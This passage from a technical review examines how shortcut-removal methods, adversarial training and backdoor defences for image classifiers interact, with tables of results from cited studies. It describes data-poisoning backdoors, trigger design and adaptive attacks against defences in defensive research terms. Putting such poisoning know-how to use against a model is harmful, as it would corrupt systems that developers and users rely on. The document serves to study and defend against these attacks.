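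These results show that relying on a spurious feature can make a model harder to attack, but the benefit depends on how much the attacker can change the image. Anyone with a photo editor could reverse the tint. A developer who tested only small pixel changes could therefore conclude that the spurious correlation had made the model safer, and miss that it had also created a shortcut attackers could exploit.

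### When adversarial training reduces reliance

In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, some networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks relied less on backgrounds than standard networks did. Their theory shows how such training can lead a network to ignore a spurious feature, but not why the network would rely on it less than a standard one does. Wang and colleagues offered an explanation in January 2026. They describe each feature by its separability, which is how clearly it distinguishes the classes.

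To simplify the mathematics, they replaced adversarial training with a two-stage procedure. They trained a linear classifier on clean data, used it to shift every example towards the wrong class, and trained a new classifier on the shifted data. They then compared the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

An ℓ∞ attack shifts every feature by the same amount, so it does proportionally more damage to a feature that agrees only weakly with the label. In a rough calculation with invented numbers, a spurious feature averages 2 in the class it indicates and −2 in the other, and it matches the label in 95% of examples. Its average agreement with the label is then 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8. The table shows how an attack of size 0.1 affects this case and two others.

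| Match between spurious feature and label | Easier feature | Core agreement | Spurious agreement | Reliance should move towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Neither | 1.0 to 0.9 (−10%) | 0.5 to 0.4 (−20%) | Core feature |
| 95% | Spurious | 1.0 to 0.9 (−10%) | 1.8 to 1.7 (−6%) | Spurious feature |
| 95% | Core | 2.0 to 1.9 (−5%) | 0.9 to 0.8 (−11%) | Core feature |

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. With moderate skew, ℓ∞ changes reduced reliance on the spurious feature across a wide range of separabilities, but with severe skew they did so only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes could make the classifier less accurate on the new test data. The researchers found no consistent benefit from ℓ2 changes.

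The experiments used linear classifiers and synthetic data with only two features. Ordinary adversarial training, which recalculates the attack at every step, gave a similar pattern on the same data. The separability of a bird or a forest is hard to measure in real photographs, so developers cannot yet use the result to predict whether adversarial training will help. The researchers also measured average accuracy across groups, which can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls.

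### Repairing spurious reliance directly

Methods for reducing reliance on spurious features usually divide the training data into groups by label and spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. The simplest method is to balance the groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, a developer could keep all 56 pictures of waterbirds on land and choose 56 at random from each of the other three groups. The background would then no longer predict the label, but only 224 of the 4,795 pictures would remain.

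Group-robust optimisation keeps all the data and changes what training tries to minimise. The best-known version is Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives its objective as the largest of the groups' average losses:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) · (sum of the losses on the n_g examples in group g)

Suppose the average loss is 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.9 for landbirds on water, 1.8 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water. Standard training would minimise the overall average, which is only 0.11 because most pictures are in the easy groups. Group DRO would minimise the highest group loss, which is 1.8 here. In practice, it gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses during training.

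Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* avoids this by training one model briefly, then giving the examples it gets wrong more weight when training a second. A model that has learned mainly the background will make most of its mistakes on birds with the wrong background, so its errors can stand in for group labels. Developers still need some examples with group labels to choose the settings.

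Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose last-layer retraining in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They take a model trained in the standard way and replace its last layer, which weights the features that the earlier layers extract, with a new one trained on a small dataset with balanced groups.

This works if the network has learned the core features but given them too little weight. To check this, the researchers trained a network on Waterbirds and tested it on pictures of birds against plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7% on the grey pictures and 73.8% on the ordinary test pictures. Even a network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds scored 94% on the grey pictures and 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

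They also repeated the stacked-picture experiments of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder core feature almost completely. When the digit always matched, the new layer could recover the core feature if it was a second digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a vehicle. The next table shows worst-group accuracy on three datasets.

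| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Balanced subset | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

Later comparisons have been less favourable to last-layer retraining. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that Group DRO generally corrected models more than last-layer retraining did, probably because it can change every layer and uses all the training data. It was also much slower, often needing hundreds of passes through the data instead of a few. The researchers applied it to models that were already trained, so the losses were often close to zero and left little to correct.

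*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* lists three problems with methods like last-layer retraining. Someone has to know the spurious feature to label the groups, the few samples in a tiny group represent it poorly, and every additional spurious feature divides the groups further.

The need to name the feature matters most for adversarial examples. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) point out in *ShortcutProbe* that group labels cannot easily capture a model's reliance on particular pixels. Their method looks for features that lead a model to give the same answer for examples of different classes, then retrains the last layer to stop using them. It needs no group labels, but it can only find features that cause mistakes on the data used for the search. A faint pattern that usually helps the model would be hard to find this way until an attacker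 exploited it.

Balancing the groups does not stop a model from relying on such patterns either, because a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well in every group keeps its weight. There is therefore no strong theoretical reason to expect these repairs to protect against small pixel changes.

### Accuracy under attack after a repair

Few studies have measured how repairs for spurious correlations affect adversarial accuracy, and the three main ones each test something slightly different. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (Zou and Liu, 2023) comes closest to a test of small pixel changes. Zou and Liu attacked models trained with methods meant to keep accuracy high when the data change. One of their five datasets was ColoredMNIST, in which a digit's colour is a spurious feature.

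An attack with 20 gradient steps reduced average accuracy to 1.4% for standard training and to at most 2.7% for four methods with results on all five datasets, so any protection was too small to be useful. On ColoredMNIST, these four methods scored between 3.9% and 8.2%, compared with 5.8% for standard training.

Adversarial training raised the average to 53.2%. However, its 51.6% on ColoredMNIST is about chance for a task with two classes. The comparison did not include Group DRO or last-layer retraining, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

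Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested two other kinds of repair in *Generalized but not Robust?*. Data filtering removes examples that are easy for simple models, on the theory that these contain the most shortcuts. Model debiasing keeps the data but changes training to discourage known or suspected shortcuts. The table shows accuracy on the test data before and after automatic changes to the text, such as swapped letters or synonyms. The first task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the second was to answer questions about a passage.

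| Training | Sentence pairs: original | Sentence pairs: altered | Questions: original | Questions: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6% | 79.7% | 63.8% | 59.5% |
| Debiased model | 81.8% | 80.1% | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Filtered data | 62.6% | 64.3% | 49.6% | 47.4% |

Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering harms robustness. The filtered models were less accurate on altered text, but they were also much less accurate on the original text, and the alterations did not reduce their accuracy more than they reduced the unfiltered models' accuracy. Filtering removed 90% of the training data, which could explain the lower accuracy without any change in reliance on shortcuts.

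The evidence of harm is stronger for handwritten digits. Filtering lowered ordinary accuracy only from 98.4% to 95.3%, and the filtered model did worse than the standard one under all ten attacks. Debiasing brought small gains on both language tasks. The researchers say in one passage that debiasing helped on digits, but they omit digits from their list of tasks where it improved robustness.

A repair can also harm robustness by moving the decision boundary, where a model's answer changes from one class to another. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* by adding a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss. In their simplest case, the model uses a single number to separate two equally common classes, which are also the two groups. The numbers for one class cluster tightly around −1, and those for the other spread widely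 around +1.

If the standard deviations are 1 and 5, the most accurate boundary is at about 0.80. It misclassifies 4% of the tight class and 48% of the spread-out one. Moving the boundary to −0.67 makes both error rates 37%. The boundary is then much closer to the centre of the tight class, so an attacker can push more examples across it. A change of up to 0.2 can turn a correct classification into an error for about 2% of all examples with the first boundary and 5% with the second.

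In experiments on photographs of faces, networks trained with the penalty made up to 9% more errors of this kind than standard networks. Tran and colleagues report similar results for methods that, like Group DRO, minimise the largest group loss. A loss function with an upper limit reduced the harm because it gave badly misclassified examples less influence on the decision boundary. Tran and colleagues defined groups by ethnicity, age range or class, rather than by combinations of a label and a spurious feature, so their results justify testing Group DRO under attack but do not establish that removing a background shortcut makes a model easier to fool.

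### Shape and texture

Image networks often identify an object by its texture when a person would use its shape. To measure this, researchers test a network on pictures in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of these pictures that the network classifies by shape. In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) suggests that reliance on texture is perhaps the main reason these networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

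Some evidence fits this idea. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that adversarially trained networks relied more on shape than standard ones and did better on silhouettes and other pictures without texture. Part of the reason is that their filters became smoother, which blocks noise in individual pixels. These findings show that adversarial training can increase shape bias, but not that increasing shape bias by other means would make a network robust.

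Borji gave a network a map of the edges in each picture to add shape information, and this improved accuracy under several kinds of attack. But one of Borji's two methods also uses adversarial training, so its success does not show that attention to shape is enough by itself.

Other researchers have changed shape bias without adversarial training and measured accuracy on blurred, noisy or restyled pictures. An attacker doesn't choose the blur, noise or restyling, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several versions of a ResNet-50, including some trained on stylised pictures that keep an object's shape but replace its texture.

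| Training | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Stylised pictures | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ordinary pictures | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |
| Ordinary pictures, last layer retrained on stylised ones | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) found that the network with by far the highest shape bias did slightly worse on corrupted pictures than the ordinary one, while the network with the lowest shape bias did better than both. Training on edge maps raised shape bias without consistently helping against corruption. The results suggest that the benefit of stylised pictures comes mostly from their variety.

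*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with a higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. Measuring shape bias is therefore a poor substitute for measuring robustness. Texture can also be a core feature, such as a zebra's stripes.

### Choosing a repair for an attack

A fix should work best against attacks that resemble the counterexamples it adds to training. Group-balanced data includes birds on the wrong background, and adversarial training adds images with small changes that cause errors. The next table applies this reasoning to three attacks.

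| Repair | Replaced background | Inserted object | Small pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups, Group DRO or last-layer retraining | Should help if the groups are based on the background | Should help if the groups are based on that object | Should help little |
| Adversarial training with a small limit | Should not be relied on, and may make the attack easier | Should not be relied on | Should help up to about the training limit |

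The evidence is strongest for adversarial training, which researchers have measured to protect against small changes but often fail to reduce reliance on backgrounds. There is also direct evidence that the group methods resist some replaced backgrounds. After last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, an attacker who put a bird on the wrong background would succeed at most about 7% of the time. This figure applies only to backgrounds like those in the test set.

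A developer who expects both kinds of attack will probably need both defenses, but combining them may involve a trade-off. When Tran and colleagues combined adversarial training with their penalty, a higher training limit moved examples further from the decision boundary but also raised ordinary error. A stronger penalty moved the examples closer to the boundary again.

Last-layer retraining may take less compute to combine protection against spurious features with protection against adversarial examples. In their Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues froze the earlier layers of adversarially trained networks and trained only a new last layer on the ordinary skewed data. Repeating this with balanced groups, and measuring both worst-group accuracy and accuracy under attack, would show how much of each kind of protection a single model can keep.

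## Do methods against shortcuts also remove backdoors?

Only some methods against shortcuts also remove backdoors, although a trigger is itself a spurious feature that somebody planted. Some methods that suppress whatever a network learns most easily do remove them. Balancing groups works poorly against backdoors because poisoned data lack the counterexamples it needs, and adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor.

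Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, state the reasoning formally. In the poisoned training data,

P(target label | trigger present) = 1

In reality, a backdoor trigger has no effect on the correct label, so the link between trigger and label changes between training and use. Their survey defines a spurious feature as one whose link to the label changes in this way. They expect methods for natural shortcuts to work on backdoors and methods for backdoors to work on natural shortcuts, but they found only a few studies that connect the two fields.

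### Why balancing groups carries over poorly

Natural spurious correlations usually have exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, and methods such as Group DRO work by giving them more weight. A planted correlation usually has no exceptions. Suppose an attacker adds a coloured square to 250 CIFAR-10 pictures of other things and labels them "bird":

| Group | Pictures | Share of training data | Share if all non-empty groups count equally |
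|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "bird", with square | 250 | 0.5% | 33% |
| Labelled "bird", no square | 5,000 | 10% | 33% |
| Other labels, no square | 44,750 | 89.5% | 33% |
| Other labels, with square | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last group, which would teach the model to ignore the square, is empty. Balancing the other three would give the poisoned pictures 67 times as much weight and probably strengthen the backdoor. *Just Train Twice* could also give them more weight, even though it doesn't use group labels. This would happen if the first model had not yet learned the square and got the poisoned pictures wrong, because the second model trains more heavily on the first model's errors.

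The developer also has to know the trigger to define the groups, and a sample of the data may not reveal it. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) found that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded nearly every time when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. A developer who inspected 200 random pictures would see one poisoned picture on average.

A developer who does find the trigger can fill the empty group. One defence reconstructs possible triggers from the trained model, adds them to pictures of every class with their correct labels, and trains the model further. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) tested this defence on CIFAR-10. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.1% when the trigger was a small sticker, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% when it was a complex watermark, perhaps because a watermark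 is harder to reconstruct.

### Defences based on early learning

A backdoor attack needs a lot of poisoned data unless its trigger is easy to learn. Li and colleagues used this to defend against such attacks. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and found that the network's loss always fell faster on poisoned pictures than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned pictures was almost zero after two passes through the data.

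Deleting the pictures with the lowest loss is not enough. Some poisoned pictures keep a high loss, and certain attacks work with only 50 or 100 of them. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore makes the network unlearn the trigger:

1. For the first 20 of 100 passes, whenever the loss on a picture falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the picture's label a probability of 61%. Clean pictures stay near this level, while the network learns many poisoned ones so fast that their loss drops well below it.
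2. The method sets aside the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss.
3. For the remaining 80 passes, it minimises the loss on the other 99% and maximises it on the 1%.

Most of the poison stays in the training set, but all of it links one kind of trigger to one label, so a small sample of it can be enough to break the link. Across ten attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. The defence was weaker against an attack that blends a second image faintly over the whole picture, which still worked 16.2% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect this is because such triggers resemble patterns in clean pictures.

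Li and colleagues also tried a method similar to last-layer retraining. They discarded the most suspicious fifth of the data and retrained only the last layers of a backdoored network on the rest. A patch trigger still succeeded 22.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 77.7%. The retraining data was not balanced across groups, so this is only indirect evidence about the group methods.

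A second early defence, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense, uses two models. Liu and colleagues explain that the first learns the spurious feature and the second learns features independent of it. The defence resembles Learning from Failure, a method for natural shortcuts in which one model learns mainly from easy examples and a second gives more weight to the hard ones.

Both defences assume that whatever a network learns first is suspect, but clean data can also be easy to learn, such as a clear photograph of a ship. Anti-Backdoor Learning unlearns 1% of the data even if nobody has poisoned it. In the original tests, this lowered accuracy on a clean dataset from 89.1% to 88.4%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a drop from 91.2% to 70.4% with the same type of network.

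### A decoy for the trigger

Zhu and colleagues give the network an easy place to store the backdoor and then delete it. Their method, Trapping and Removing, has five steps:

1. Add a small side branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, alongside the main network. For a ResNet-18, it has three short blocks, each of which can concentrate on one part of the picture.
2. Train both branches together for one pass. The side branch picks up the trigger faster, while the main network learns more about the objects.
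3. Combine the two branches' predictions, giving more weight to the less certain one.
4. Add penalties that push the branches apart.
5. After training, delete the side branch and use only the main network.

The third step measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a branch puts all its probability on one label and rises as the probability spreads out. If H is the entropy of a branch's prediction, the main network's weight is

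H(main) / (H(main) + H(side))

If the entropy is 0.9 for the main network and 0.1 for the side branch, the main network's weight is 0.9, so it can still learn the easy clean pictures that the side branch has already learned. With equal fixed weights, that knowledge stayed in the side branch, and accuracy was only 82.2% after the branch was removed.

This weighting also exposes the main network to the poisoned pictures, so the fourth step is necessary. One penalty makes the branches represent each picture differently, and another makes their predictions differ. A third keeps each branch away from what the other learned in the previous pass, and the last holds the side branch to its own earlier direction. In tests on five attacks, leaving out any one of the four penalties raised the attacks' average success rate from 0.5% to between 30% and 89%.

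Zhu and colleagues attribute the side branch's tendency to learn triggers to simplicity bias. At the start of training, both branches received equally strong gradients. Within six passes, the side branch's gradient on poisoned pictures was more than 20 times the main network's for a patch trigger, and more than 1,000 times for two clean-label attacks. On clean pictures, the ratio stayed near 1. The advantage is temporary, because without the penalties the main network eventually learns the trigger too.

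The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the researchers' default poisoning rate of 10%. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, and Dynamic uses a different trigger for each image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, average of ten attacks | Attack success, average of ten | Patch | Dynamic | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 94.5% | 100% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 83.7% | 28.2% | 0.7% | 94.2% | 41.7% |
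| Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense | 84.7% | 34.7% | 2.1% | 33.8% | 24.8% |
| Trapping and Removing | 93.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The new method removes nearly all of the attacks' success and lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate test with a smaller network, it took about 27% longer than normal training. On unpoisoned data, that network's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.4%.

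A success rate of 0.0% is lower than one would expect from a network that ignored the trigger. If a network is right 94.5% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would put about 0.6% of pictures from other classes in the target class. The main network has probably learned to avoid the target label when it detects the trigger. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, it confidently assigns a poisoned training picture to a third class, which is neither the target nor correct. An attacker might be able to hide a real member of the target class by putting the trigger on it. The usual attack success rate would miss both kinds of error, because it leaves out pictures from the target class and counts only pictures that the network labels as the target.

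### Attacks designed against the decoy

Zhu and colleagues also tested three attacks by an opponent who knows the defence. Each attack optimises faint triggers on a substitute model and limits every pixel change to 8/255.

| Aim of the attack | Success before defence | Success after defence | Clean accuracy after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make poisoned pictures slow to learn | 99.99% | 0% | 94.5% |
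| Stop the side branch from learning the trigger | 99.8% | 0.01% | 94.2% |
| Make poisoned pictures resemble clean ones inside the network | 80.8% | 1.9% | 90.0% |

The researchers explain that the triggers lost their special properties when the defender trained a new network from different random weights. In the second attack, for instance, the side branch still learned the trigger first. These triggers therefore transferred poorly in the tests, but a stronger attacker could optimise against several substitute models at once, as Tao and colleagues did to find natural triggers that transfer.

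The defence's sensitivity to its own settings is a more serious concern. For the smaller network, the side branch needed two blocks. With one block or three, WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, succeeded about 80% of the time instead of 1.3%. Removing the part that concentrates on one area had the same effect. Patch triggers failed with every version, so a developer who tested the defence by planting a patch wouldn't discover that the branch was the wrong size. Zhu and colleagues suggest starting with their standard design and adjusting it for new attacks, but a developer can't adjust it for an attack they don't know about.

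Rare triggers also need more testing. The researchers tested poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, but Narcissus can work at 0.05%. They found that a higher poisoning rate helps the side branch capture the trigger, so an attacker who poisons very little of the data may have an advantage.

It is also unclear whether a decoy would remove natural shortcuts. The method is designed to return easy, useful knowledge to the main network, and the link between water and waterbirds is useful for 95% of the Waterbirds training set. A defence that preserves accuracy on ordinary data may preserve this shortcut too.

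### Using backdoor detection to find natural shortcuts

Ideas from backdoor detection can also be applied to shortcuts. Liu and colleagues point out that backdoor detectors look for unusual training losses, neuron activity or internal representations, and suggest looking for similar signs of natural shortcuts. *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) tested a method on shortcuts that other researchers had designed to detect backdoored networks.

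The method records how strongly each neuron responds to a set of inputs. If ρ is the correlation between two neurons' responses, the distance between them is

d = 1 − ρ

A program connects all neurons closer than some threshold, then gradually raises the threshold. Loops of connected neurons appear and later fill in. A loop's persistence is the difference between the thresholds at which it appears and fills in. Dolatabadi and colleagues expected shortcuts to leave more persistent loops because a shortcut makes groups of neurons throughout the network respond together.

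They trained ordinary networks to recognise ten attributes in CelebA, such as blond hair, and compared them with networks trained to rely less on gender. For blond hair, the ordinary networks had an average persistence of 0.138 across the five longest-lasting loops and a worst-group accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 0.088 and 78.2% for the others. The ordinary networks had higher average persistence for all ten attributes, but for "young" the averages were 0.095 and 0.089, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs.

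This supports the idea that backdoors and natural shortcuts leave similar traces. But the two sets of networks also used different training methods, which could affect the loops for reasons unrelated to gender. The researchers add that the measure is not calibrated, so a developer can't directly compare different models' scores. A high score also doesn't show which feature is spurious, and both a developer and an attacker would need to know that.

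### How adversarial training can help a backdoor

Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training, which helps a network resist small pixel changes, made networks more vulnerable to backdoor triggers. They put a small sticker on correctly labelled pictures of one class, amounting to 5% of the training data, and compared standard with adversarial training.

| Dataset | Accuracy under small pixel changes: standard | Adversarial | Backdoor success: standard | Adversarial |
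|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 93.4% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 18.4% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

One proposed explanation is that an adversarially trained network relies more on robust features. A sticker used as a backdoor trigger is a robust feature because the small changes used in adversarial training can't erase it, and it always appears with the target label. Tsipras and colleagues had to make birds harder to recognise before a network would learn their trigger. Adversarial training may have the same effect, so the attacker wouldn't need to alter the images this way.

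NeurIPS accepted the paper, but the meta-reviewer questioned in the published meta-review whether "trade-off" was the best description. The meta-reviewer suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and therefore pick up triggers consistent with a class more readily.

The result also depends on the kind of adversarial training. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the earlier findings incomplete in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. On CIFAR-10, they too found that a patch trigger became more successful as the ℓ∞ perturbation limit used in training rose to 12/255. At 16/255, the trigger's success rate fell close to zero, but clean accuracy was only about 70%.

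Training against spatial changes, which move pixels instead of changing their values, was much more effective because it distorts the patch. It cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.0% but also lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 84.2%. Random movements that lowered accuracy about as much left the success rate at 45.0%. Spatial training did not work well when the attacker blended a second image faintly over the whole picture, but ordinary ℓ∞ training with a limit of 4/255 reduced that attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%.

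Since a defender doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. Across seven attacks, this cut the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%; with Anti-Backdoor Learning, the rate was 61.2% in the same tests. The combined training also lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from about 76% to 56%, and one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues also report that spatial training defended against most patch attacks with wrong labels, but not against those that poisoned 10% of the data.

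The dispute is therefore mainly about how far to generalise. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several studies as finding that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make models more vulnerable to backdoors. The original result and the reply are both consistent with this cautious claim, and neither supports using adversarial training as the only defence against all attacks. Small pixel changes and spatial changes do not produce counterexamples for a trigger such as a hat on a cat.

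A developer who needs protection against small pixel changes can still add a separate defence against backdoors. In Weng and colleagues' tests, reconstructing and unlearning the trigger cut the success rate of a complex watermark in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 92.7% to 1.2%. The same defence left a 39.3% success rate in the standard network, but the attack on that network used wrong labels and the attack on the adversarially trained one did not, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.
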